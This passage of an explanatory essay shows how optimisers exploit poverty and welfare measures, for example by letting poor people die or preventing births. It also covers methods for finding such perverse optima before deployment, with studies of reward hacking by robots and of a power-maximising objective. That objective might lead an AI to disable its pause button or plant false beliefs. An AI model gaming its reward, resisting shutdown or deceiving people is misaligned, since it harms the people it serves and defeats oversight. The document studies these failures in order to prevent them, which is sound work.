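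With α at 2, who gets the village's 30 units depends on δ. Below 0.10, the poorest gets everything. Between 0.10 and 0.24, the person at 90 gets 10 units and the poorest gets 20. Above 0.24, the people at 80 and 90 get everything, just as with the headcount. Few people could say whether the δ for the shame of poverty should be 0.08 or 0.25, but they may well have a view on who should get the grain. Bourguignon and Fields suggested in 1990 that economists could first decide which allocation is right and then look for the measures that produce it.

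The other repair keeps the measure but restricts the planner. *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint* (Subramanian, 2004) adds the rule that the poorer of two poor people must never receive less than the other. A planner who minimises the headcount can no longer skip the poorest. According to Subramanian, the optimum is to lift the poorest person to the threshold, then the next poorest, and so on until the budget runs out.

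With a budget of 100, that plan gives the poorest villager 80 units and leaves three people poor. Giving 20 units to each of the three poorest and 10 to the person at 90 also obeys the rule and scores better. This plan costs only 70 units and leaves two people poor, but the poorest villager ends up with 40 units instead of 100. Subramanian's result excludes it through an earlier assumption in the paper, that planners give money to the poor only if it reduces measured poverty. The first two payments of 20 lift nobody over the line, so such a planner would not make them. An optimiser would, because without them the rule would not let it help the people near the line.

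### A planner who maximises the Human Development Index

The procedure also works for indices that combine several needs. The UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, education and income per head. Its designers included income as a proxy for the resources people need for a decent standard of living.

Engineer, King and Roy (2008), in *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning*, solved for the plan that maximises the index with limited resources. The planner tends to push consumption towards its minimum and spend as much as possible on health and education. Including income in the index does not serve its intended purpose, and mainly distorts how spending is split between health and education.

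Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 60 and the state spends 20 each on health and education. If the planner cuts consumption to 10 and raises spending on health and education to 45 each, national income is still 100. Health and education improve, so the index rises, but people have almost nothing to spend on themselves.

Engineer and colleagues also found that the best plans tend to be equitable, a pleasant surprise given that nothing in the index penalises inequality. This may be because the first clinic in a district adds more to life expectancy than the tenth. Working out a specification's recommendations by hand can therefore rule out a suspected fault as well as reveal a new one.

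They propose either dropping income from the index or replacing it with net income, which is income minus spending on health and education. Dropping income removes the distortion, but consumption then counts only through its effects on health and learning, so an optimiser would still cut it. Net income looks better for this purpose, because in the invented country it falls from 60 to 10 and the index reflects the loss. But solving again reveals another problem. Net income per head is an average, so it would stay the same if a few families did all the consuming.

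### When the poorest villager dies

All these planners work with a fixed population. If the optimiser can affect who is alive, the village has a much cheaper optimum.

Suppose the woman with 20 units dies and the budget is left unspent. Four people remain, with 50, 80, 90 and 150 units, and P₂ falls from 0.188 to 0.075. Spending the whole budget on her would have lowered it only to 0.110. If the optimiser then divides the budget and her 20 units among the other three poor people so that each has 90, P₂ falls to 0.0075.

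Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that all commonly used poverty measures improve when a poor person dies, which later economists call the mortality paradox. Even the headcount improves slightly in the village, from 4/5 to 3/4. They connect this to an older problem, citing the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that a theory that maximises average happiness has to recommend the death of everyone below the average.

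Kanbur and Mukherjee fix this by including people who died early in the count. They choose a normal lifespan, suggesting about 80 years, and count everyone who would still be alive if they had reached it. If poor people in a stable population die at 40, the count includes one dead poor person for each living one. Each dead person also needs an assumed income, which can be no higher than their income when alive.

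The simplest version counts the dead as fully deprived, with a holding of zero. The death of the poorest villager then raises P₂ to 0.260, and sharing out her grain only lowers it to 0.228. Both are worse than 0.188, so her death is no longer optimal.

Other assumed incomes work less well. If the dead woman counts as still holding 20 units, her death alone leaves the score at 0.188, so Kanbur and Mukherjee describe this version as neutral towards death. But her death also frees her grain for others. Giving it to the villager at 50 lowers the score to 0.156, so an optimiser with no budget of its own would gain by letting her die.

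The well-off villager is in even more danger. Kanbur and Mukherjee assume that someone who was never poor would not have become poor, so his death adds nothing to measured poverty. If he dies and the optimiser divides his 150 units among the other four, each of them reaches 97.5 and P₂ falls to 0.0005. The assumption is reasonable for a statistician, since a rich man's death does not make a country poorer in the usual sense, but it would give an optimiser a motive to kill the villager. Counting every dead person as fully deprived, rich or poor, removes this motive in the village, because P₂ after his death would then be 0.2005.

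The repaired measure still has a fault unrelated to death. If one well-off person moves into the original village, P₂ falls from 0.188 to 0.157 even though nobody has more grain, because the formula divides the same shortfalls by six instead of five. Four such newcomers bring the score down to 0.104, which is lower than spending the entire budget can achieve. An optimiser could get the same effect by merging the village with a rich neighbour.

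### Counting lost years as deprivation

Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, object to assumed incomes altogether. They count an early death as a deprivation in itself, whatever the person would have earned. Their main index adds years of poverty to years of life lost:

$$GD = \frac{p + \gamma d}{n + d}$$

Here *n* is the number of people alive this year and *p* the number of them who are poor. *d* is the total number of years lost by people who die this year before an age threshold, set at 50, counting the years each person had left until that age. The weight γ sets how bad a lost year is compared with a year in poverty.

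The repair raises measured deprivation considerably. In 2015 the 113 low- and middle-income countries in Baland and colleagues' data had 703 million poor people and lost 402 million years of life to early deaths. With γ at 1, total deprivation was 17.2 per cent, compared with a poverty headcount of 11.7 per cent. They calculate that leaving out early deaths misses at least 36 per cent of total deprivation.

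The index also changes some assessments of progress. In Botswana, extreme poverty fell from 33.6 to 29.5 per cent between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years during the HIV epidemic. The poverty headcount therefore improved, but the index stayed roughly level. Across all countries, the index moved in the opposite direction from the headcount in 8.4 per cent of five-year comparisons. So the paradox has some effect on ordinary statistics, even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

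A more obvious repair would have been to average separate poverty and early death rates. Baland and colleagues use a small example to show what goes wrong. Two people are born each year and nobody lives for more than two years. At first both one-year-olds are poor, so half the living are poor, nobody has died early, and the average is 0.25. If one of the poor one-year-olds is dead instead, the average rises to 0.29. If both are dead, it falls back to 0.25. An optimiser would avoid the first death, but once it had happened would gain from the second. This happens because the death rate's denominator includes the dead, while the poverty rate's includes only the living. The Human Poverty Index, an earlier UNDP measure, had the same flaw.

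Their own index avoids this by putting both kinds of deprivation over the same denominator, but it still needs another round of testing before anyone optimises for it. Baland and colleagues set the weight γ at 1 as a cautious minimum, because a lower weight would count extending a poor person's life by a year as harmful. But at exactly 1, a lost year counts the same as a year in poverty, so saving someone who would otherwise stay poor does not improve the index. An optimiser therefore needs a weight above 1, and it is hard to say how far above. In later work on a related index, Baland, Cassan and Decerf found that assuming poverty is no worse than death settled only about a third of the comparisons in which poverty and mortality point in opposite directions.

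The age threshold brings the mortality paradox back for older people. When a poor woman of 60 dies, her death removes a poor person from the index and adds no lost years, so the index improves. The index also counts whether people are poor but not how poor they are, so with a fixed population the optimiser would again help those nearest the poverty line. It is also still an average, so well-off newcomers lower it.

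### Minimising suffering

One way to deal with the newcomers is to add up the squared shortfalls without dividing by *N*. The village's total is 0.94, and a well-off newcomer doesn't change it, but anyone with even a small shortfall raises it. A child who will live quite comfortably on 95 units adds 0.0025. An optimiser would therefore get a better score if she were never born, and an empty village would get the best possible score, zero.

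A more dramatic example is well known in philosophy. Karl Popper had proposed that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness, a view now called negative utilitarianism. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so the weapon would reduce suffering, and on Popper's view the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked. The philosopher Simon Knutsson notes that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument against his own theory three years earlier.

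This section uses Smart's method, which is to take the theory literally, suppose the optimiser has a powerful enough option, and look at the result. The argument applies to any needs specification that only counts shortfalls, whatever its authors think about suffering. Several replies are possible, and each in effect repairs the specification.

Popper had two further principles, against tyranny and for tolerating the tolerant, and a ruler who kills everyone presumably violates both. Smart answered that these principles are justified by their consequences, since tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and that misery cannot occur if the explosion kills everyone. Even if the principles did not depend on their consequences, he thought, someone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would override them. This answer is weaker when applied to an AI, because a specification can include "kill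 nobody" as a limit on what the optimiser may do, as Bourguignon and Fields did with their ban on taking money, and then no improvement in the score can override it. The optimiser would then search for options the limit does not cover, such as discouraging people from having children.

Smart preferred to count happiness as well as suffering, so that the loss of good lives weighs against the weapon. In a needs specification, this would mean giving credit for each person whose needs are met. The optimum then moves to the other extreme, towards as many people as possible, each exactly at the threshold. Kanbur and Mukherjee recall the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that adding up happiness can rank a huge population whose lives are barely good above a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. A crowded world in which everyone's needs are just met might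 be fairly good if the thresholds are as high as Gough's, but it would be grim with those of the MPI.

Counting the dead as fully deprived also stops the specification from favouring extinction, but only over a limited period. If all five villagers die as newborns, and the dead count until they would have reached 80, the total is 5 × 80 = 400. If the village survives and stays as short of grain as it is now, its total grows by 0.94 a year and passes 400 after about 426 years. A specification that covers a longer period would favour extinction again, so the result depends on the fifth piece of the specification, the population and period it covers.

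Hayry, in *Exit duty generator*, replaces suffering with needs to avoid Smart's conclusion. The theory aims to reduce the frustration of two needs: not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. Killing people who want to live presumably frustrates the second. When reducing one person's frustration would increase another's, Hayry defers the case for a fuller ethical analysis. That is sensible for a person thinking about ethics, but a specification has to score every state. The closest equivalent to deferring would be an optimiser that stops and asks people whenever it meets such a conflict, which could be most of the time in a village short of grain.

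### What a derivation by hand requires

An optimum can be worked out by hand only if the model is simple enough. The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures are easy to optimise because each person's term depends only on her own holding. Amartya Sen's poverty index also includes inequality among the poor, so each person's contribution depends on everyone else's holdings. Bourguignon and Fields therefore had to work with special cases. They found that the best plan sometimes helps the poorest, sometimes the richest of the poor, and sometimes both.

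In one case, ten people are below a poverty line of $20: one has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10. Giving it all to the poorest person produces a poverty index of 0.0494, and lifting the two richest over the line produces 0.0493. The best plan uses ten cents to lift the richest over the line and gives the rest to the poorest, which produces 0.0450. This plan would have been hard to guess from the formula, and guessing would be far harder for a specification with eleven needs and millions of people.

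Simplifying the model can also hide the problem. Bourguignon and Fields assume that the planner knows exactly who is poor and can send any amount to any of them. Real governments can do neither, and one that targets aid poorly might never reach the people just below the poverty line. An optimiser with good records would come much closer to meeting these assumptions.

The other requirement is a complete list of what the optimiser can do. The mortality optimum was in the formula from 1984. Bourguignon and Fields solved that formula correctly in 1990 but did not find this optimum, because their planner could only hand out money and death was not among its options.

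Asking what might change each symbol in the formula catches some omissions. In P_α, *y* changes when people get grain, but also when someone edits the ledger. *N* changes with births, deaths, migration and the drawing of boundaries. Even the threshold *z* can change if it is defined as half the median holding, because the optimiser could lower it by making people in the middle poorer. Each way of changing a symbol is another option to include when solving again.

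This check covers only the routes people think of, and a capable optimiser may find a combination of permitted actions that nobody on the project would have considered. When there are too many combinations to work through by hand, a computer has to search them.

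## Searching for perverse optima by computer

A computer search needs the specification and a world model, a program that predicts the results of actions. A planner tries sequences of actions in the model and keeps those that score well on the specification. People then judge whether they would want the predicted outcomes. All of this happens before anyone deploys the system, so a plan that would starve the village harms no real people.

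### From the specification to the reviewers

Besides the specification and the world model, the planner needs a starting state, a list of possible actions and a period to plan for. The list of actions matters as much as it does in a derivation by hand, but a computer can handle a much longer one. If the planner can take one of ten actions each month, there are a trillion possible plans for a year.

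No planner can try every possible plan, so a common method is to start with random plans, keep the best, change them slightly and repeat. If the world model is a neural network, the planner can also calculate which small change to a plan would raise the score fastest.

The planner should return many different high-scoring outcomes, because the top ten plans may all be versions of one trick. Each outcome also needs a description of things the specification doesn't score. For example, reviewers who see only the amount of grain in the store won't know that it is mouldy.

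The reviewers should judge each outcome before they see its score. If they reject an outcome, the authors repair the specification and run the search again.

Searching directly for outcomes that score well but are bad would require a formula for how good an outcome really is. Such a search would be more efficient, but anyone who had that formula would use it as the specification.

### Inventing behaviour for people to judge

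Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built an early version of this procedure called ReQueST. It has no written specification. Neural networks learn from a user's labels what she considers good, and their predictions serve as the reward. The method has four steps:

1. A program acts at random and trains a world model on what happens.
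2. A planner uses the world model to invent behaviour.
3. The user labels each step of that behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The networks learn from the labels, and the process returns to step 2.

The planner generates four kinds of behaviour: that with the highest predicted reward, that with the lowest, that on which the networks' predictions differ most, and that least like anything the user has labelled. The first is the most relevant here, because if the networks wrongly classify a state as good, a planner that maximises predicted reward will tend to reach that state, and the user can correct the mistake before deployment.

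This happened in a simple navigation task, in which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. In the initial examples, the agent moved up and to the right until it reached the goal. The networks extrapolated that reward would keep rising further up and to the right, so the first reward-maximising behaviour ended in the far corner, well past the goal. After the user labelled the corner as neutral, later reward-maximising behaviour gathered inside the goal.

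Reddy and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the networks classified as good. The rate fell to a low level and stayed well below that of two methods in which the user judged only states the agent had visited. The final agent never entered the trap, whereas agents trained by the other methods failed 75 per cent of the time.

The test favoured ReQueST, because the agents trained far from the trap and then started next to it. When they started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. Leaving out the reward-maximising behaviour did no harm in this task. That behaviour exposed the mistake, but the other three kinds were enough to correct it. The experiment shows that a search can bring a wrongly scored state to someone's attention. It doesn't test whether a person would recognise the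 problem, because the "user" was a program that knew the right answers.

### Predicting which failures training will favour

A planner shows what the specification rewards most. It also helps to know whether ordinary training would push a system towards a particular failure. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict this for robots with little computation.

In one of their tasks, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward comes from Robometer, an AI model that estimates the probability of success from a recording of the attempt. Robometer gives high scores to robots that open the upper drawer instead. After training on this reward, the robot succeeded in 10.2 percentage points more of its attempts, but it also opened the wrong drawer in 10.9 points more. Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well.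 When the reward instead measured how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

The prediction relies on a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalises the system for moving away from its initial behaviour. The best policy (rule for choosing actions) under those conditions is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

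Here *τ* is one run, *π₀(τ)* is how likely the run was before training, and *r(τ)* is its score. A smaller *β* means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all runs.

Suppose a system makes 100 attempts to feed the village. Ten attempts feed everyone and score 0.90, ten fill the stores with mouldy grain and score 0.95, and eighty achieve little and score 0.30. With *β* at 0.3, the share of attempts that feed everyone rises from 10 to 31 per cent, the share that fill the stores with mouldy grain rises from 10 to 36 per cent, and the share that achieve little falls from 80 to 33 per cent.

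To check a reward before training with it, Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, which has already learned to imitate demonstrations. They label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the reward. They predict trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

Nine studies tested the check, some using a second task in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. "Repaired" means that Robometer scored images in which the simulator had returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position.

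| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object runs | Average score of competing runs | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object runs before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B (another AI judge) | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, policy already trained on AI judges' scores | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
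| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, similar decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, similar decoy, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, similar and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, similar decoy, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

All nine of the check's predictions were correct. In the five studies where it predicted an increase, training on the reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome, and in the other four it produced no more. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, while a single training run took 5,040.

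The predictions depend on which runs someone decides are competing with each other. On the drawer task, a wrong-object run competed with all other runs. On the stacking task, the policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the right cube. If Luo and colleagues had used the drawer rule for stacking, they would have wrongly predicted an increase in two of the nine studies. With the cubes swapped, for example, wrong-object runs averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all runs.

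The formula is also better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. For one reward that combined Robometer with a separate success detector, the formula predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, but it rose by 15.5.

For a needs specification, the check's main limitation is that it only covers failures that somebody has already thought of and that the initial system sometimes produces. If a system never edits the ledger before training, the check can't predict whether it will learn to. A planner can find failures that nobody has listed, and the check can then estimate whether training would make them common, but only if some of the initial runs show them.

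### An objective whose consequences its designers worked out

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for AI systems and examine what it would make them do. The system maximises people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. This resembles autonomy on Doyal and Gough's list, and the system doesn't have to know which goals anyone actually has. A person's power, in bits, is

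$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

*V(g)* is the probability that she would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, and *ζ* is above 1 so that reliable options count for more. If *ζ* is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with four goals that each succeed half the time has 0 bits. The rule for combining people's power gives extra weight to those who have the least.

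Heitzig and Potham analysed several simple situations by hand. Many of the results are reassuring. The system would commit to responding to commands predictably, because people can reach more goals if they know what it will do. It would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. If power grows in proportion to resources, the system would divide resources equally.

Other results are less welcome. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would generally disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. But it might disable the pause button too if it calculated that its help was valuable enough.

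They also trained a simulated robot on a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, with no information about her goal. The grid had one person, a key and a door, so the robot had no opportunity to disable a pause button or mislead people about each other. The analysis by hand found problems that this experiment could not have revealed.

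Heitzig and Potham had already built some safeguards into the objective, including extra weight for people with little power and a limit on how hard the system optimises. They suggest guarding against false beliefs by penalising any gap between how people expect others to behave and how the system predicts they will behave, but they haven't tested this. They also question whether the worrying behaviours are undesirable, since these occur only when they increase total human power. That defence assumes the formula measures power correctly, but manipulation that raises the score could equally be evidence that it doesn't.

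They find that the system would avoid overwhelming a person with options, but it could still offer more than she can reliably choose from. If each option serves a different goal, the highest-scoring number of options is about (*e^β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where *β* now measures how reliably she picks the option she wants. With *ζ* at 2, the value in their experiment, and *β* at 3, that is about 19 options. The same model of her choices implies that she would then pick the option she wants only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent if she had five options. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 1.8. That error rate might be acceptable for a choice of films, but not for a choice of medicines. Raising *ζ* to 5 would reduce the highest-scoring number of options to about five.

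*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised formula from axioms. One axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged, so an optimiser can't raise the total by bringing in well-off newcomers, as it could with an average. However, adding anyone with limited power lowers the total, so an optimiser could still gain by preventing births, as it could with a sum of shortfalls, and by letting people die if the formula stopped counting them. This problem would arise even in a village of five people, whereas Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025 that population ethics might cause difficulties "in very large contexts".

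### Errors in the world model

The planner maximises the score that the world model predicts, so it favours plans whose results the model overestimates. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, but the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will then look about 3.2 points better than it is. This error tends to grow as the planner tries more plans.

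Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in their own proposal, particularly about how people behave. With the menu of 19 options, for example, if *β* is 3 in the model but 1 in reality, the person will pick the option she wants only 13 per cent of the time, while the planner will still compute a score of 2.4 bits.

Errors in the model can also hide faults in the specification. If the model wrongly allows ten harvests a year, the planner will fill the village's stores that way, and reviewers will see a well-fed village and have no reason to object. With a correct model, the planner might have had to take grain from the poorest villager, which would have revealed that the specification permits this.

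One precaution is to score the best plans again in a second, independently built world model and to investigate any whose score drops sharply. Another is to limit the planner to realistic outcomes. ReQueST does this by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

*J(τ)* measures the property the planner is searching for, such as high predicted reward, and *p(τ)* is the probability the world model assigns to the behaviour. A larger *λ* keeps the planner closer to the model's training data. Reddy and colleagues found that no single setting suited every task. In a car-racing game, loosely constrained behaviour was incomprehensible, so they had to restrict the planner to behaviour that was possible under the model. In the navigation task, that restriction would have kept the planner away from the trap, so the method worked only without it. Perverse optima are usually unlike anything in the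 model's data, so testing a needs specification requires searches with both strict and loose settings.

### Optima that only a stronger planner would find

Even with a perfect world model, a planner may miss the optimum. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "unforeseen maximum" for an optimum that the people who set a goal never considered, often because they had a sensible way of achieving it in mind and stopped looking. He uses "edge instantiation" for the tendency of an optimum to lie at a strange extreme of what is possible. Repairing the goal often just moves the optimum to another extreme.

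In the village, the authors might respond to the mouldy grain by counting only edible grain. The indicator still measures how much each person holds, so eating lowers it. Once everyone's store is full, the optimum is to lock the stores so that nobody can eat. A planner that controls the doors as well as deliveries may find this plan quickly, but if the planner can only deliver grain, it will never find the plan and the repaired specification will appear to work.

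In the invented feeding attempts, changing only the strength of optimisation can change the result. With *β* at 0.3, successful attempts become three times as common. With *β* at 0.01, more than 99 per cent of attempts deliver mouldy grain and fewer than 1 per cent feed everyone, because mouldy grain scores 0.05 higher and strong optimisation magnifies small differences in score.

Luo and colleagues observed the same reversal on the drawer task. In two training runs, the system could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of movement, and it settled on the highest-scoring ones. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 22 to 107 out of 128 attempts, and successes fell from 22 to 8. When they trained the whole policy on the same kind of reward, successes and wrong-drawer failures both rose.

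Whoever runs the search should therefore repeat it with more computing time and more available actions, including some that the deployed system isn't supposed to have. If each increase turns up a new kind of optimum, there are probably more to find. Results that stop changing are mildly reassuring, but a much stronger optimiser could still find something new.

### Outcomes that look good to reviewers

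Reviewers can also fail to see what is wrong with an outcome. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge long and complicated behaviour, such as the management of a public transport system. The outcomes of a needs specification are at least as hard to judge, because they may involve millions of people over decades. Reviewers will have to rely on summaries, which may leave out the same things as the specification.

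Using an AI to review the outcomes doesn't automatically solve this problem. Robometer is a kind of AI reviewer, and a fairly good one by the usual measure. Across 20,992 attempts at the drawer task, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 81 per cent of the time. But in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer. A reviewer's accuracy on typical outcomes is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the highest-scoring ones, which are the ones a planner produces.

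The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed using an AI as a devil's advocate. A model describes a possible world by a set of variables that matter to people, such as health, happiness and equality. Armstrong points out that all of these could look excellent in a world that is horrible to live in, because the set may omit something important and a description like "human happiness" may only be accurate in worlds similar to today's.

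The devil's advocate compares the proposed world with the present one and has to produce a statement that meets three conditions:

- It accurately describes a difference between the two worlds, in terms a person can understand.
- It adds something that the model's variables don't already capture.
- The person agrees that it is important.

Other AIs can defend the proposed world before the person decides. If the devil's advocate fails to produce such a statement, the model counts as an adequate description of that world.

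In the case of the woman with the AI companion, for example, the specification counts her higher relatedness score as an improvement, but the devil's advocate could tell reviewers that she now sees far less of her friends. That is true, the score doesn't reflect it, and most people would probably consider it important. The authors would then have a specific omission to discuss.

The scheme assumes a reliable test of whether a person has understood a description correctly, and building one may be as hard as the original problem. A devil's advocate that has less information than the planner could also miss what the planner has done. Or it could raise a valid objection to every outcome, because almost any large improvement makes something worse, and reviewers can't reject them all. Asking it for the most serious omission in each outcome would help reviewers compare them.

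A team writing a specification can at least measure how well a language model plays devil's advocate before relying on it. They could delete a need such as medical care from the specification, have the planner optimise what remains, and ask the model what is wrong with the result. Repeating this for each need would show how often the model names the missing one. They should also give it outcomes from the complete specification, to see how often it raises objections that people consider trivial. A high success rate would still apply only to omissions the team knew about, since they can't delete a need they never thought to include.

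## Comparing the specification's verdicts with human judgments on edge cases

A planner returns only the outcomes that the specification scores highest. The rest of the ranking matters too, because a system with little power, or one that has to manage a drought, must choose among outcomes that are all fairly bad. A team can test this part of the ranking by describing pairs of situations, asking people which is better, and comparing their answers with the specification's scores. The test requires well-chosen cases and some idea of how far to trust people's answers, but no world model or trained system.

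### Building the cases

Everyday cases drawn at random test very little. Deprivations tend to occur together, so a household with electricity usually has a better floor, more schooling and better-fed children than one without. In many random pairs, one household is better off in nearly every respect, and any specification that gives each need some weight will rank the pair correctly. If a specification is wrong about one random pair in a hundred, a test with 50 pairs will miss the fault about 60 per cent of the time, but an optimiser might still find it quickly.

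An edge case is a situation chosen because the specification's verdict is most likely to differ from people's judgment. Testers can find them by examining each part of the specification.

To test a threshold, the team can compare a tiny gain that crosses it with a large gain that does not. If the threshold is 100 units of grain, for example, they can compare giving one unit to a villager who has 99 with giving 60 units to a villager who has 20. Time limits create similar cases, since nothing changes for the parents on the day their child's death stops counting in the MPI.

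For the weights, each case should set two needs against each other, such as medical care for one household against clean water for three.

People with unusual needs show whether one indicator and one threshold suit everybody. The MPI counts safe water as close enough if the round trip on foot takes less than 30 minutes, but a woman who lives alone and cannot walk has no way to fetch it. A pregnant villager may need 120 units of grain, but a threshold of 100 would count her as well fed if she received 105. An indicator based on body weight could improve during her pregnancy while she eats too little.

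A test case for adaptation, in which people get used to what they lack, needs two people in the same circumstances who feel differently about them. Suppose two women both left school at eight, and one resents it while the other says she has never missed it. They score the same on years of schooling, but the second woman scores higher on a satisfaction questionnaire. The team can ask people whether she needs schooling any less than the first.

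The hand derivations already provide cases in which the population changes, such as when well-off newcomers lower average poverty or a 60-year-old's death improves an index of lost years.

Each pair of cases should differ in only one respect. If people compare a deaf farmer in a drought with a hearing teacher in a flood, nobody can tell which difference decided their answer.

The team can also use a computer to score many situations under several plausible versions of the specification, then keep the pairs of situations that the versions rank differently. The decision about the village's 30 units of grain is such a case, because setting α = 0 leads to the opposite plan from setting α = 2.

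### Extracting the specification's verdict

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested reward functions that researchers had published for training self-driving cars. They compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Of the ten publications they studied in detail, nine gave enough information to work out both totals. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed got the higher reward.

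A wrong ranking reveals a fault, but not how large it is. And a correct ranking can still hide one, because it leaves open how much risk the specification would accept. For that, Knox and colleagues used indifference points. Take three outcomes, where *A* is worse than *B* and *B* is worse than *C*. The indifference point is the probability *p* at which *B* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives *C* with probability *p* and *A* otherwise:

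$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

*G* is the score. In the driving case, *A* was a crash, *B* was staying parked and *C* was a successful trip. Knox and colleagues converted *p* into the number of kilometres per collision at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked equally.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash at 2,000 times the estimated rate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. All of them date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the cars now on the road. The method is still useful, and it found flaws in both rewards that had passed the ranking test.

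A needs specification can fail in the same way. Take P₂ after the repair that counts a dead villager as holding no grain. Suppose the poorest villager, who has 20 units, could fetch 30 more from across a flooded river. If she succeeds, P₂ falls from 0.188 to 0.110. If she drowns, it rises to 0.260. The repaired measure ranks the three outcomes correctly, but its indifference point is

$$p = \frac{0.260-0.188}{0.260-0.110} = 0.48$$

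An optimiser that minimised the expected score would therefore send her across even if she had a 50 per cent chance of drowning.

An indifference point can also help to set a number that nobody knows how to choose directly. Suppose people would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of death in this case. A successful trip lowers her term in the formula from 0.64 to 0.25, a gain of 0.39. Her death must then count as about 39 for a 1 per cent risk of it to cancel a 99 per cent chance of that gain, but the repair set it to 1.

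With many pairs, the team can summarise the results by subtracting the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and dividing by the number of pairs. If there are no ties, this is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. But a specification could score 0.98, with only one disagreement in a hundred pairs, and still send villagers across the river. The team should therefore report agreement separately for each type of case, and look first at the disagreements people feel most strongly about.

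### A child's death and three household items

In a household that is already poor, a child's death (weight 1/6) adds as much to the MPI as three missing living-standard items (3 × 1/18).

Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research department, objected to this soon after the index appeared. In *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* (2010), he asked how anyone could treat a child's death as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and lacking basic possessions such as a radio or a bike.

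The formula has even stranger implications. The child mortality indicator is yes-or-no, so a second death in the same household adds nothing to its score. Every member also receives the household's score, so among households that are already poor, one wood stove in a family of nine adds as much to the index (9 × 1/18) as a child's death in a family with three surviving members (3 × 3/18). If a child dies in a household with no other deprivations, the household's score stays below the cut-off, so the death adds nothing to measured poverty.

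Ravallion's deeper complaint was that the MPI adds up different dimensions of poverty without a sound basis for weighting them. When economists add up what a household consumes, they can use market prices as weights, which economic theory justifies under certain conditions. No such theory supports the MPI's weights. Ravallion preferred to report each dimension separately and to settle trade-offs openly in each country.

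Sabina Alkire, who co-created the index, replied the next day in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Alkire, 2010). She accepts that the weights are value judgments and argues that this is a strength, because they are public and anyone can criticise them or recalculate the index with different weights. Death and illiteracy may have no market price, but giving them no weight does not seem right. She also points out that exact weights may be unnecessary if comparisons come out the same over a range of weights.

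In *Understandings and Misunderstandings*, Alkire and Foster consider it reasonable to check a measure's trade-offs against some notion of welfare, but note that economists often ignore the result. For example, the headcount stays the same when a poor person loses any amount of income and a better-off person gains, yet it remains the headline statistic because people can understand it. Alkire and Foster recommend testing robustness by recalculating the results with other plausible weights.

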